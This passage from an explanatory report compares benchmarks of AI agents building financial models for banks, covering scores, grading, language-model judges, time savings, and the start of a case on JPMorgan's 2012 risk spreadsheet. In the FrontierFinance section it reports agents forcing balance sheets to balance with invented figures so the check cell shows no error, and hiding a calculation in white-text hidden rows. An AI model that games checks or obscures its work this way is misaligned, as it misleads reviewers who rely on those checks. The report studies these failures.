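Two of the published examples show how little a reader can tell about a model from its headline number. In the first, a banker and GPT-5.4 each modelled RTX (formerly Raytheon) buying General Dynamics, a rival defence company. The banker found that the deal would raise RTX's earnings per share by 14.5%, and the agent found 15.2%. The agent's total for the cost of the deal was also within the 5% tolerance. But the agent scored 54. Its opening balance sheet for RTX was off by $1.8 billion because it had omitted the part of RTX's subsidiaries that belongs to other shareholders, and it had typed in RTX's net income where the rubric required a formula.

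In the Uber DCF, Claude Opus 4.6 valued the business at $174.7 billion, while the banker valued it at $84.5 billion. The agent's workbook contained no formulas, which would have made it unusable whatever the valuation. The gap in value comes mostly from assumptions that the request left open. As printed, the request sets the discount rate at 12% and assumes a sale at the end of 2031 for 15 times that year's EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), but it gives no growth rates. The banker assumed that revenue would grow by 7% a year and most costs by 6%, which led to EBITDA of $9.8 billion in 2031. The agent assumed faster growth and a steady fall in costs relative to revenue, which led to EBITDA of $20.0 billion.

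The rubric nevertheless made it critical for the value to be within 5% of the banker's. That is demanding, given that Lu and colleagues found no two analysts within 10% of each other on share price. The banker's figure also depends on a debatable choice. The sale takes place seven years after the valuation date, but the printed figures add up to $84.5 billion only if the sale price is discounted over six and a half years. Discounting it over seven gives about $80.6 billion, which is barely inside the tolerance. So agents lost some valuation points for disagreeing with one banker. This doesn't apply to the points they lost for unbalanced balance sheets or missing formulas.

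### Which assignments were hardest

Averaged over all nine models, merger models were among the hardest assignments, while DCFs and LBOs fell in the middle:

| Type of assignment | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Operating model (a forecast of one company) | 3 | 55.3 |
| Teaser (a short document to interest buyers) | 5 | 53.0 |
| DCF | 18 | 47.2 |
| LBO or credit model | 15 | 46.4 |
| Pitchbook (slides to win a client's business) | 8 | 45.3 |
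| Comparables | 10 | 42.7 |
| Merger model | 6 | 35.2 |
| Capitalisation table (a company's debt and shares) | 3 | 34.4 |

Several of these groups are too small to rank with confidence. In the broader categories, agents averaged 50.7 on client and marketing materials and 44.8 on financial modelling and scenario analysis. The best agent, GPT-5.4, scored almost the same on both (58.8 and 57.5). The average gap comes largely from language models such as Claude Opus 4.6 (60.3 and 49.0) and xAI's Grok 4 (39.9 and 26.2). Weakness at spreadsheets therefore looks like a fixable fault in particular language models.

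Lau and colleagues suspected that agents mainly lacked banking knowledge. To test this, they asked the people who wrote the assignments to add two layers of text to each request. The first explained definitions, conventions and ways of reasoning that an experienced banker would know, and the second described the expected layout and labels. Each layer raised scores significantly.

The researchers conclude that training on banking material would help, which is plausible. But the added text, especially the layout instructions, also gave the agent more information about the rubric's criteria. Some of the gain may therefore come from a clearer request, which would also help a new employee. In practice, a banker could get better work from these agents by writing much longer instructions, but this would use up some of the time saved.

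### Limits and later scores

The assignments are probably easier than a banker's real job in some ways, because they leave out much of what makes it difficult. The terms of the deal don't change halfway through, and the data come mostly from standard sources, whereas documents in a live deal are often incomplete or contradictory. The assignments are probably harder in other ways, because the agent can't ask a colleague what the request means, revise its work after a manager's comments, or use the templates and past deals that a bank's own staff would have. The benchmark also reflects US practice and contains no confidential information.

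The study doesn't report what a second, independent banker would have scored on the same rubrics, so the distance between 58 and a typical junior banker is unknown. (FrontierFinance, the subject of the next section, does grade human experts.)

Handshake AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it supplies experts to train AI models and so benefits from a finding that the models lack expert knowledge. But it published the assignments, rubrics and judge, so others can check the grading.

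The scores depend heavily on the version of the test. In *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, a workshop paper on an earlier version, Lau, Wei and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of the eight models tested, at 33.8%. The same model scored 52.3 on the full benchmark.

Developers have since replaced the leading models in the study, and at least one newer model has a much higher reported score. The Shanghai company MiniMax released M3 in June 2026 and reported that it scored 76.1 on BankerToolBench, in a table that SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* reproduces. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 58.1, because MiniMax used a different harness and, more importantly, a different judge, its own earlier model M2.7. MiniMax gives no figures on how well that judge agrees with bankers. If the two scores were on the same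 scale, far more than 16% of M3's outputs would probably be above 80. Some of the 18-point difference is probably real progress, but there is no way to tell how much.

Training aimed at the benchmark could also raise scores. Lau and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, on 80 of the assignments, and its score on the other 20 rose from about 1 to 13 out of 100. The researchers ask developers not to train on the public assignments, and they keep a private set that could reveal whether a model has been fitted to the public ones. Developers can still train for the work without using the benchmark. *Hy4 Preview*, which describes an open model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, says that in-house finance analysts were among the experts who helped to build the model's training data.

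Newer models do well on a related test, Mercor's APEX-Agents. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* reports that an agent running Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3% of the test's investment banking assignments, whereas the older Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11.9%. Mercor, like Handshake AI, offers bankers' expertise to improve AI work. APEX-Agents seems less demanding than BankerToolBench, so an agent could do well on it and still fail to produce a working merger model. Lau and colleagues found that its banking assignments took people 1.4 hours on average, that only 17% required the agent to produce a file, and that most had fewer than three criteria.

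## FrontierFinance: agents and human experts build the same models

FrontierFinance compares agents with human experts, which BankerToolBench does not. Researchers at S&P Global, its AI company Kensho, and MIT published the benchmark in April 2026. Finance professionals who built ten of its models scored 77.2% on average and took 18.3 hours per model. An agent running GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% on the same ten tasks and took just under an hour on each. Someone still has to check the agent's models, repair most of them and rebuild a few, so a firm would save less than the 17-hour difference per model.

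(An unrelated benchmark of the same name, *FrontierFinance* (2026), tests agents on investment research questions.)

### The tasks and the people

The benchmark has 25 tasks, five for each of five types of model: three-statement models, DCFs, LBOs, merger models and lender models. A lender model forecasts whether a company can keep up with its debt payments, even in bad years. All the tasks involve real companies. For example, one is about Cisco's purchase of Splunk, and another is about whether the cruise operator Carnival can repay new debt.

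One task is to model the buyout of Electronic Arts, the video game company. A fund pays $210 a share for 260 million shares, or $54.6 billion, and borrows $18 billion. The task specifies the loan terms and the tax rate, but the builder must make the five-year forecast and justify every assumption. The builder must also collect the company's accounts from its regulatory filings, include a switch for the circular interest calculation, and write slides for the fund's investment committee.

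The agents worked on a computer with a web browser, LibreOffice and Python, and were told never to ask questions. The human experts had two to five years' experience in finance, including two or three of building models. They volunteered their time, and the researchers asked them not to use the Excel plug-ins they normally use, which probably slowed them down. Experts and agents both received the rubric along with the task. An analyst rarely knows in such detail how a manager will judge a model, so both groups would probably do worse on an ordinary request.

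### How the models were graded

A model has to meet minimum conditions before it earns any points. In the Electronic Arts task, it must use the correct filings and financial year and not mix figures from different periods. Electronic Arts' year ends on 31 March, so a builder who treats it as a calendar year scores zero however good the rest of the model is. With only ten tasks, one zero could lower an average by about seven points, more than the gap between the humans and GPT-5.4.

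A model that passes can earn partial credit on each criterion. The criterion for linking interest to the forecast, for example, works like this:

| Interest expense in the forecast | Points |
|---|---|
| Linked to the debt schedule, with a working circularity switch | 30 |
| Linked, but the switch is missing or broken | 15 |
| Typed in as a number | 5 |
| Missing or wrong | 0 |

The researchers set the points according to how much work a fault would take to fix, and most points reward sound construction. Of the 940 points in the Electronic Arts rubric, 180 are for the slides and only 30 are for the quality of the revenue and expense forecasts. A builder could therefore lose very few points for a poor forecast, even though the fund's return depends on it.

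### The results

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Models quicker to rebuild than repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The humans scored higher on average, but an agent outscored the human on some tasks. The last row, which shows how many financial models graders would have discarded, is more useful to a manager than the scores. Opus 4.6 scored only nine points below GPT-5.4, but graders would have discarded three times as many of its models. The researchers argue that even the six-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the humans is critical, because the missing points often reflect a financial model that nobody can audit. That argument is stronger for Opus 4.6. The difference between one discarded model and two could easily be due to chance.

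A finance expert graded the humans' models, while two or three annotators graded each agent's model and a finance analyst checked their scores. The annotators had finance degrees and two or three years' experience with financial data, but they had mostly built templates rather than whole models. Their scores correlated almost perfectly with the lead expert's (0.965, where 1 is perfect). But scores can correlate this closely even if one grader is consistently five points stricter, and a difference of that size would remove most of GPT-5.4's deficit or nearly double it, depending on who was stricter.

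The human experts were weakest on judgement. Their models worked and were easy to follow, but some forecasts held a cost at a fixed percentage of sales or averaged a few recent years despite a visible trend. By contrast, Lu and colleagues, who tested 55 people and 24 agents, found that senior analysts scored only 3.6 points lower on judgement than on construction, while agents had a larger gap. The two findings are compatible if judgement improves with seniority, since the FrontierFinance experts were fairly junior.

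### How the agents went wrong

Both agents made errors in how information flows through a model. They linked forecasts to the wrong years and combined unrelated quantities in one formula. Neither could build a correct feedback loop, such as the one between interest, cash and debt.

The agents also often typed in values where the model needed formulas, as in BankerToolBench. Sometimes they built an elaborate workaround instead of using a standard feature. Modellers usually make a sensitivity grid with Excel's built-in data table, which recalculates a model for each combination of two inputs. One agent instead built about 88 hidden, unlabelled rows and formatted the text in white, so a reviewer who unhid the rows would still have seen nothing.

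The worst faults got past the checks meant to catch them. In several cases the agent made the balance sheet balance by inserting an implausible, invented figure. The check cell then shows no error, so a reviewer who relies on it will miss the problem. A balance sheet that visibly fails to balance is less dangerous because the reviewer knows to look for the cause.

### A judge that was too generous

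The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the agents' work on all 25 tasks. Even with the rubric, it gave much higher scores than people did:

| | People, 10 tasks | Language-model judge, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 83.0% |

The two columns cover different sets of tasks, but easier tasks can't plausibly explain the gap. If the judge had given the ten shared tasks the same scores as people did, GPT-5.4 would have needed to average 98.6% on the other 15 to reach 87.5% overall, and Opus 4.6 would have needed 97.1%. Those 15 tasks are of the same five types as the shared ten.

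The rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades to 0.63, from 0.20 when the judge gave each workbook a single quality score from 0 to 100 without it. A correlation of 0.63 is good enough to give some idea of which models are better, but not to decide whether a particular workbook is ready to use. The judge ranked GPT-5.4 above Opus 4.6, as people did, but the gap between their scores was half as large.

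Poeltl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they regraded 303 workbooks from three agents with a second judge. The stronger judge was stricter but ranked the agents in the same order. Scores from a language-model judge are therefore safer for comparing agents than for deciding whether their work is good enough. For high-risk uses in finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating judges against human-rated work and having experts check the judges periodically.

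Developers' own figures need the same caution. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model averaged 87.3% on an internal test of spreadsheet tasks that a junior banker might do. This doesn't contradict the 70.9%, because the tasks are different, but such a score doesn't guarantee that a manager could use the financial models GPT-5.4 builds.

### When delegation saves time

GPT-5.4 built its models about 19 times as fast as the humans, but a firm that delegates the work also needs time to review and repair it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that took an expert 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast before counting review and failures. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and experts preferred it to a human's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed all of its work and redid the rest from scratch, the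 speed-up fell to 1.12 times. With the weaker GPT-4o, delegation took longer than doing the work by hand.

Redoing every failed draft is too pessimistic, because some drafts need only small repairs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that GPT-5's speed-up could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on the cost of fixing a failed draft. FrontierFinance narrows this down a little, because its graders separated models worth repairing from those worth discarding. Let *p* be the chance that a model has to be rebuilt. If all the others need some repair, delegation saves time when

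agent time + review + *p* × human time + (1 − *p*) × repair time < human time

Solving for the repair time gives

repair time < human time − (agent time + review) / (1 − *p*)

Dividing by 1 − *p* spreads the time the firm spends producing and reviewing discarded models across the usable ones.

Suppose review takes 2.5 hours. Delegating to GPT-5.4 then saves time if repairs take less than 18.3 − 3.47 / 0.8, or about 14 hours, on average. For Opus 4.6 the limit is 18.3 − 3.21 / 0.4, or about 10 hours. If repairs took five hours, a finished model would take an average of 11.1 hours with GPT-5.4 and 16.2 with Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 would then save about 39% of the human's time, a large saving but far below the 95% calculated from the raw times alone.

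The 2.5 hours is an assumption, and repair time is unknown. The calculation also treats the ten tasks as typical, assumes that a person rebuilds a discarded model from scratch in the usual 18.3 hours, and counts an hour of waiting for the agent as an hour of work. Changing one assumption at a time moves the limits considerably:

| Assumption changed | Longest average repair, GPT-5.4 | Longest average repair, Opus 4.6 |
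|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 hours | 10.3 hours |
| Review takes 27% of the human's building time, as in GDPval (4.9 hours) | 10.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| The human needs only 12.5 hours | 8.2 hours | 4.5 hours |
| A manager also spends 2.5 hours reviewing the human's model | 17.1 hours | 16.5 hours |

The third row uses the researchers' original estimate of how long the tasks would take. The experts took much longer, partly because following the rubric added work. An analyst working in the usual way might take closer to 12.5 hours, so there would be less time to save.

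The last row is the fairer comparison for most firms, because managers review junior analysts' models too. The table excludes the time needed to rebuild one of the ten human models, and including it would favour the agents further. On these figures, delegating to GPT-5.4 probably saves time, since a repair that takes 14 hours would be close to a full rebuild. Whether delegating to Opus 4.6 saves time depends on the assumptions.

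Reviewers will also miss some errors. Lijo suggests working out how much loss a missed error would have to cause to cancel the saving. In the example with five-hour repairs, GPT-5.4 saves about seven hours per model. If delegation let a serious error through in one additional model in ten, it would be worthwhile only if each such error took less than about 70 hours to deal with. That might be true of an internal draft, but it is unlikely for a model that sets the price of a $54.6 billion purchase.

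### How much ten tasks can show

Ten models per builder give only a rough estimate of the chance of a rebuild. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 3% to 56% for GPT-5.4, which had two models discarded, and 26% to 88% for Opus 4.6, which had six discarded. At a 56% rebuild rate, using GPT-5.4 would still save the firm time if repairs took less than 10.5 hours. At 88%, using Opus 4.6 would lose time even if repairs took no time, because the firm would spend so long reviewing and rebuilding models.

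The human data are just as limited. Each task has only one human model, so a low score might reflect a hard task or an expert having a bad week. Human times ranged from 6.5 to 35 hours, partly because of the order of the work. The experts built the LBO models first, then finished the lender models in about seven hours because much of the logic was the same. A team that builds the same type of model every week could average far less than 18.3 hours.

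The agents' scores are also out of date. In *The Future of S&P AI Benchmarks*, Kensho explains why it retired two earlier finance tests in July 2025, little more than a year after their release. The best closed model had scored 88% on one of them at launch, and within a year a model that could run on a high-end laptop had surpassed that score. By October 2026 a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, led a different test, Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), with 76.67%.

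Better agents won't remove the time spent on review. Even if every financial model were perfect, 2.5 hours of review plus GPT-5.4's running time would come to 3.47 hours, so delegation could be at most 5.3 times as fast as the human experts. To go faster, a firm would have to make the models quicker to check or trust the agent enough to check less. Cutting GPT-5.4's rebuild rate from 20% to 5% would save about 2.7 hours per model if repairs took no time, and less otherwise. Halving the review time would save 1.25 hours on every model.

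## The Excel Modeling Benchmark and MBABench: where agents' workbooks fail

Agents have kept improving since these tests, but they still get many numbers wrong. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, found in October 2026 that the leading agent on its Excel Modeling Benchmark passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. On MBABench, the spreadsheet test from Columbia Business School, the best score was 20 points lower on medium-hard tasks than on easy ones.

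### Seven types of model, built in two ways

The Excel Modeling Benchmark has 103 tasks like those junior analysts do at investment banks and private equity funds. They cover LBOs, DCFs, merger models, operating models, comparables, dataroom summaries (analyses of the data a company discloses to possible buyers) and a mixed group that includes 13-week cash forecasts and project finance models. Finance experts wrote the tasks and reviewed one another's work. They expect an expert to take at least five hours to build each model. Most tasks come with the necessary data, so the agent has little research to do.

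In one sample task, the agent has to turn a software company's raw sales data into four linked sheets that show how much revenue came from new customers, how much came from existing customers buying more, and how much the company lost when customers left. The workbook must also let the user switch off any product or region.

Each agent does every task in two modes:

- In template mode, the agent receives the expert's workbook with all the values and formulas removed, and fills it in. Its score is the share of graded cells whose values match the expert's.
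- In scratch mode, the agent builds the workbook from nothing. A language-model judge then checks its numbers, formulas and presentation against a rubric, and the score is the share of checks passed.

In the customer task, one numerical check is whether a certain group of customers brought in $24,640 in December 2019. A formula check is whether the retention rate uses the right components. A presentation check is whether the word "Customer" appears before each customer's number.

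Vals AI recalculates every workbook in Excel before grading it. The overall score averages the two modes and gives the seven types of model equal weight. Published scores come from 51 tasks that Vals AI keeps private, so developers can't easily train on the answers.

### The scores so far

The best score was 69.4% when Vals AI launched the benchmark in July 2026, and 76.7% on 20 October. Costs vary far more than scores:

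| Agent | Score on 20 October | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7% | $15.93 | 30 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.2% | $11.80 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | $6.01 | 10 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.5% | $1.28 | 10 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | $12.06 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.5% | $0.14 | 17 minutes |

GPT-6 Luna scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 14 cents instead of $12.06. The price difference matters less to a bank than it seems, because even $16 is small next to the cost of the hours someone spends reviewing the financial model.

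Vals AI has since released version 1.1, which uses a newer judge. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), a ranking that combines several tests, lists version 1.1 scores as of 25 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 77.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon with 76.5% each and GPT-6.2 Astra with 76.0%.

The increase from 76.7% to 77.4% is too small to count as clear progress, because some agents' scores changed by more than that between versions. Of seven agents scored under both versions, five changed by a point or less, but Meta's Wonder Full gained 3 points and its Wonder gained 5.

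### Right formulas, wrong numbers

In scratch mode, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of formula checks, 81% of presentation checks and 64% of numerical checks. The other agents in the top ten scored almost the same, with 85% to 90% on formulas and 60% to 65% on numbers.

(These rates probably leave out runs that produced no gradable workbook. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 53.5% in scratch mode, which is lower than all three of its published rates.)

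Fable 5.1 did only slightly better on numerical checks than the older Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 61% of them. Fable 5.1's lead comes mostly from template mode, where it scored 80.8% against 71.1% for Opus 4.8.

A formula passes its check if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. Suppose an agent is modelling the made-up company from the first section, whose running costs are 80% of sales. The agent reads the ratio from the wrong year and enters 82%, but makes no other mistake.

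| Cell | Formula | Right value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | last year's sales × 1.10 | 110 | 110 |
| Running costs | sales × cost ratio | 88 | 90.2 |
| Profit before tax | sales − running costs − depreciation − interest | 15 | 12.8 |
| Tax | profit before tax × 20% | 3 | 2.56 |
| Net profit | profit before tax − tax | 12 | 10.24 |
| Cash left to repay debt | net profit + depreciation − rise in unpaid bills − machinery | 8 | 6.24 |
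| Debt at year-end | opening debt − cash left | 32 | 33.76 |
| Next year's interest | debt at year-end × 5% | 1.60 | 1.69 |

Seven of the eight numbers are wrong, even though all eight formulas are right. The balance sheet still balances because profit is 1.76 too low and debt is 1.76 too high. If the agent had instead entered the wrong interest rate for next year alone, only the last number in the table would be wrong.

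This is also Vals AI's explanation for why agents do worst on LBOs and DCFs. Both are long chains of calculations, so an early mistake affects almost everything after it. In a summary of customer data, a wrong figure for one customer changes that customer's row and the totals, but leaves the other rows intact. Claude Fable 5.1's scores fit this explanation:

| Type of model | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
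| Dataroom summary | 87% |
| Comparables | 82% |
| Merger model | 81% |
| Operating model | 75% |
| Mixed group | 72% |
| LBO | 70% |
| DCF | 70% |

A workbook may therefore need less repair than its low numerical score suggests. In the example, changing one cell from 82% to 80% corrects all seven wrong numbers. Vals AI doesn't report how many separate mistakes caused the failed checks, so a workbook with a third of its numbers wrong might need one correction or dozens. The reviewer also has to find the wrong input first, and won't find it by reading the formulas.

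Wrong inputs often come from misreading the source. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a test of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents. In 57% of 1,567 failed attempts, agents settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and stuck with it. A reviewer might save time by asking the agent where each input came from before looking at any calculations.

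### What a template changes

Fable 5.1 got 80.8% of the graded cells right when it filled in a template, compared with 64% of the numerical checks when it built a workbook from scratch. The two figures cover different cells, and template mode may include more of the easy ones. But the agent can also see from an empty template which calculations the expert chose and in what order. A bank that gives an agent its own templates may therefore get more accurate numbers than it would expect from the scores for building from scratch.

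Most weaker agents scored lower with a template. Grok 4.5, for example, scored 38.3% in template mode and 67.3% in scratch mode. Vals AI attributes this to stricter grading, since template mode requires the right value in exactly the right cell. Scratch mode also gives credit for formulas and presentation, which are easier for agents.

Template mode compares only values, so a typed number can pass where the expert used a formula. To prevent this, some tasks require a switch between base, good and bad cases. Vals AI then checks the results in each case, so it can detect a typed number that should have changed with the case.

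### MBABench: scores fall as tasks get harder

Yen and colleagues took their tasks from two modelling competitions, the Financial Modeling World Cup and ModelOff, and from Wall Street Prep, a training course. The median reference solution uses 933 spreadsheet functions, compared with 10 in *SpreadsheetBench*, an older test by Ma, Zhang and colleagues made up of 912 questions from online Excel forums. A high score on *SpreadsheetBench* is therefore weak evidence that an agent can build a whole model.

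MBABench grades a workbook on three dimensions:

- Accuracy: whether the results are right and the agent did everything the task asked for.
- Formula: whether the calculations still work when someone changes an assumption, and whether a reader can follow them.
- Format: whether the layout, number formats and colours make the workbook easy to read.

The second dimension penalises some formulas that give the right answer. For example, an agent could calculate a company's total expenses from its debt, interest rate and cash in a single long formula. A manager in a hurry would struggle to check it, so the rubric calls for separate cells that show each step. Claude's Excel add-in often wrote such "mega-formulas", and they usually worked.

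The researchers rated each task's difficulty by its scope, the modelling involved, and the knowledge of finance and Excel it required. An easy task (level 2) doesn't require deep financial expertise, while a recent graduate would need an experienced modeller's help with a medium-hard one (level 4). Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had the best score on easy tasks, 92.4 out of 100, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex had the best score on medium-hard tasks, 72.6. Most agents did worse on the harder tasks even though they spent longer on them.

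The drop may be more serious than it looks. Poeltl and colleagues found that an untouched input file would score around 50% on the successor to this test. If the same is true here, the best agent earned about 85% of the points above that baseline on easy tasks but only 45% on medium-hard ones. MBABench has few tasks at level 5 and none at level 6, so it can't show how agents handle the hardest work.

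Some failures on harder tasks are obvious as soon as someone opens the workbook. ChatGPT's Excel add-in built a working model for part of the 2015 ModelOff finals and created a sheet for the answers, but left that sheet empty. On another task, ChatGPT Pro built neat tables whose lookups failed, which left more than 100 error messages in the model. Some easy tasks had obvious failures too. In one, ChatGPT Pro's model sheet contained only a few lines of typed text and numbers, although it had put a lot of work into the rest of the workbook.

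### How far to trust the judge

The judge in MBABench is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yen and colleagues found that it agreed with 92% of 408 expert annotations. A judge can score this high while missing many faults if most items have none, so the researchers also report two other measures. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on faulty and sound items, was 0.88. The F1 score, which combines the share of faults the judge caught with the share of its reported faults that were real, was 0.85.

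If the F1 score refers to faults, the three figures imply that experts found faults in about 29% of items, and that the judge missed about a fifth of those faults and wrongly reported faults in about 3% of the sound items. MBABench scores are therefore probably a few points too high, like those of BankerToolBench.

The judge can still catch errors that an answer key would miss. One task required a company's earnings over the last twelve months, recalculated each quarter. Claude's ordinary web version added up the wrong four quarters but happened to get the right number because earnings had barely changed. The judge marked the formula wrong and noted that the answers were "coincidentally unaffected".

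For example, suppose a company earned 5 in each of the last five quarters. A formula that correctly adds up the latest four quarters gives 20, and so does one that mistakenly adds up the four ending a quarter earlier. If a manager changes the latest quarter's earnings to 7, the correct formula gives 22, but the wrong one still gives 20.

The other example is the trading simulation from the first section, which the judge failed because the agent had pasted in its results. A proper solution would have used helper columns to split the trading rules into steps, so a reviewer could follow each trade. Both workbooks could have scored full marks for these cells in Vals AI's template mode, unless the task also tested other cases.

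### The same language model in different products

On MBABench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored substantially higher in their developers' products than in Yen and colleagues' own harness. The products were Claude Code and Claude Cowork for Anthropic's model, and OpenAI's own products for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading language models had similar scores in the researchers' harness.

One likely reason is that the researchers' harness was quite limited. It gave the agent 19 tools for reading, writing and formatting spreadsheets, but none for running its own code, and it stopped after 15 rounds. Claude Code and Codex can write a program that fills thousands of cells, run it and fix errors. If all three harnesses that Lau and colleagues compared let agents run code, that could also explain why the harness hardly mattered in their results. Yen and colleagues could not identify the cause because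 they can't see how the commercial harnesses work.

Experts who inspected the workbooks found that the Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than Claude's web version, even though the add-ins are made for spreadsheets. They mixed font colours, left out units and often typed in values where formulas belonged. In one extreme case, Claude's add-in typed in an entire model, including revenue that it should have calculated from the number of orders and the price, though it did well on many easier tasks.

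Vals AI runs every language model in the same harness, so the comparison is fair. But banks buy products built on these models, and a product could perform better or worse than its model's ranking suggests.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The headline scores measure such different things that comparing them directly makes little sense:

| Benchmark | What the agent produces | What the percentage counts | Best score |
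|---|---|---|---|
| Excel Modeling Benchmark | A financial model, mostly from supplied data | Cells and checks | 77.4% |
| MBABench, medium-hard tasks | A workbook for a competition or training task | Weighted criteria | 72.6% |
| APEX-Agents, investment banking | Often a few exact figures | Tasks with every figure right | 71.3% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | One answer | Questions answered correctly five times out of five | 54% |
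| BankerToolBench, April 2026 | Workbooks, slides and documents | Assignments that scored above 80 | 16% |

APEX-Agents is the easiest benchmark to misread because its score is the percentage of tasks an agent gets entirely right. One sample task from Mercor supplies a finished merger model. The agent changes two assumptions, the savings from the deal and the buyer's share price, and fills in two small tables showing how the deal affects each company's shareholders. It passes if all eight figures are right to two decimal places. This is useful work and the grading is strict, but the agent doesn't have to build the model.

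Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* describes the tasks as "multi-hour", but Lau and colleagues put the banking tasks in the version they examined at 1.4 hours on average. Most are shorter than the Excel Modeling Benchmark's five-hour minimum. According to Mercor, current agents can edit and extend a complex model but cannot reliably build one from scratch.

The number of criteria matters as much as the length. If an agent passed each criterion 90% of the time and its failures were independent, it would get everything right on 73% of tasks with three criteria, 43% of those with eight, and almost none with 150. In practice, failures tend to occur together. In the merger task, one wrong assumption would probably make all eight figures wrong. This helps explain why the leading agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 71.3% of tasks completely right, only slightly below its average score of 77.1% with partial credit.

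Rankings also change from test to test. Gemini 3.7 Flash led Mercor's banking ranking in September but came 13th on the Excel Modeling Benchmark in October. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Vals AI's test but seventh on Mercor's. Merger models were among the hardest assignments in BankerToolBench but are among the easier ones for most agents on Vals AI's test. BankerToolBench has only six merger assignments, so differences between the particular tasks could explain this.

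A second benchmark can also give reason to doubt a score. MiniMax reported that its M3 model scored 76.1 on BankerToolBench, with another MiniMax model as the judge. On the Excel Modeling Benchmark, M3 scored 47.8%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52.6%. Lau and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's work met their acceptable standard only 10% of the time. A lenient judge or training aimed at BankerToolBench seems more likely to explain M3's 76.1 than M3 being better suited to bankers' assignments.

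Artificial Analysis tests whether an agent is consistently right, which the other headline scores don't show. GPT-5.5 answered 66% of questions correctly on an average attempt and 50% correctly on all five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 66% chance of success, it would have answered only about 13% correctly all five times. Its failures are therefore concentrated on particular questions, and asking again would often not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less consistent. It answered 81% of questions correctly at least once but only 41% every time, so a firm using it would have to check every answer.

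### 77% of checks is not 77% of models

Suppose two agents each build 100 financial models, with 100 checks per model. The first builds 77 perfect models and fails every check on the other 23. The second passes 77 checks on every model but always makes an error that leaves the valuation wrong. Both pass 77% of the checks, but the first agent has produced 77 usable models and the second none.

Vals AI doesn't publish the share of workbooks that are free of serious errors, so you can't tell from its scores which of these agents the current leaders resemble. It warns that work with a high score is substantial but incomplete, and not ready for a client. All checks within a task also count equally, so an agent gets as much credit for putting "Customer" before each customer's number as for getting a revenue figure right.

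On BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 earned 58% of the points but met every critical criterion on only 2% of assignments, though those proportions won't carry over to newer agents or other tests. To estimate how many usable models an agent would produce, a bank could give it 20 of the bank's past assignments, count how many results a manager would accept, and measure how long the others take to fix.

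## Finding errors in a model: JPMorgan's 2012 spreadsheet and tests of AI reviewers

To repair a workbook, someone must first find its errors, and neither people nor agents do this reliably. In laboratory experiments, people who checked a small spreadsheet alone found about half to two-thirds of the errors researchers had planted. In a 2026 test on much larger workbooks, the best agent fully repaired 12 out of 100. Fixed checks, such as whether the balance sheet balances, catch some errors that people and agents overlook. But they usually miss a formula that is wrong in the same way everywhere, like the one JPMorgan, the largest US bank, had in 2012.

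### A risk model run by copy and paste

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which managed about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. These contracts work like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. Other traders called the person behind the huge trades the "London whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened from nearly 90,000 documents, interviews, and the findings of the bank's task force.

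JPMorgan's spreadsheet calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. The bank limited VaR to $95 million for its Chief Investment Office (CIO) and $125 million for the whole bank. In mid-January 2012, the CIO's trades pushed VaR over both limits. The CIO's managers were developing a new VaR model, which they expected to cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer temporarily raised the bankwide limit to $140 million, and a week later the bank approved the new model. On the day it took effect, the new model put the CIO's VaR at $66 million, half the old model's $132 million.

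The bank approved the model in a hurry and then ran it badly:

- The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. This time, its reviewers did little testing on past data and did not compare the two models' results.
- The reviewers noted that staff calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which they called "error prone". They asked the CIO to automate the process but set no deadline, and it never did.
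- The model's developer, Patrick Hagan, also operated it and reported to the trading side of the business. Hagan entered data into several spreadsheets every trading day, which often took hours.
- The model included a component that the reviewers had never tested or approved.

### Dividing by the sum

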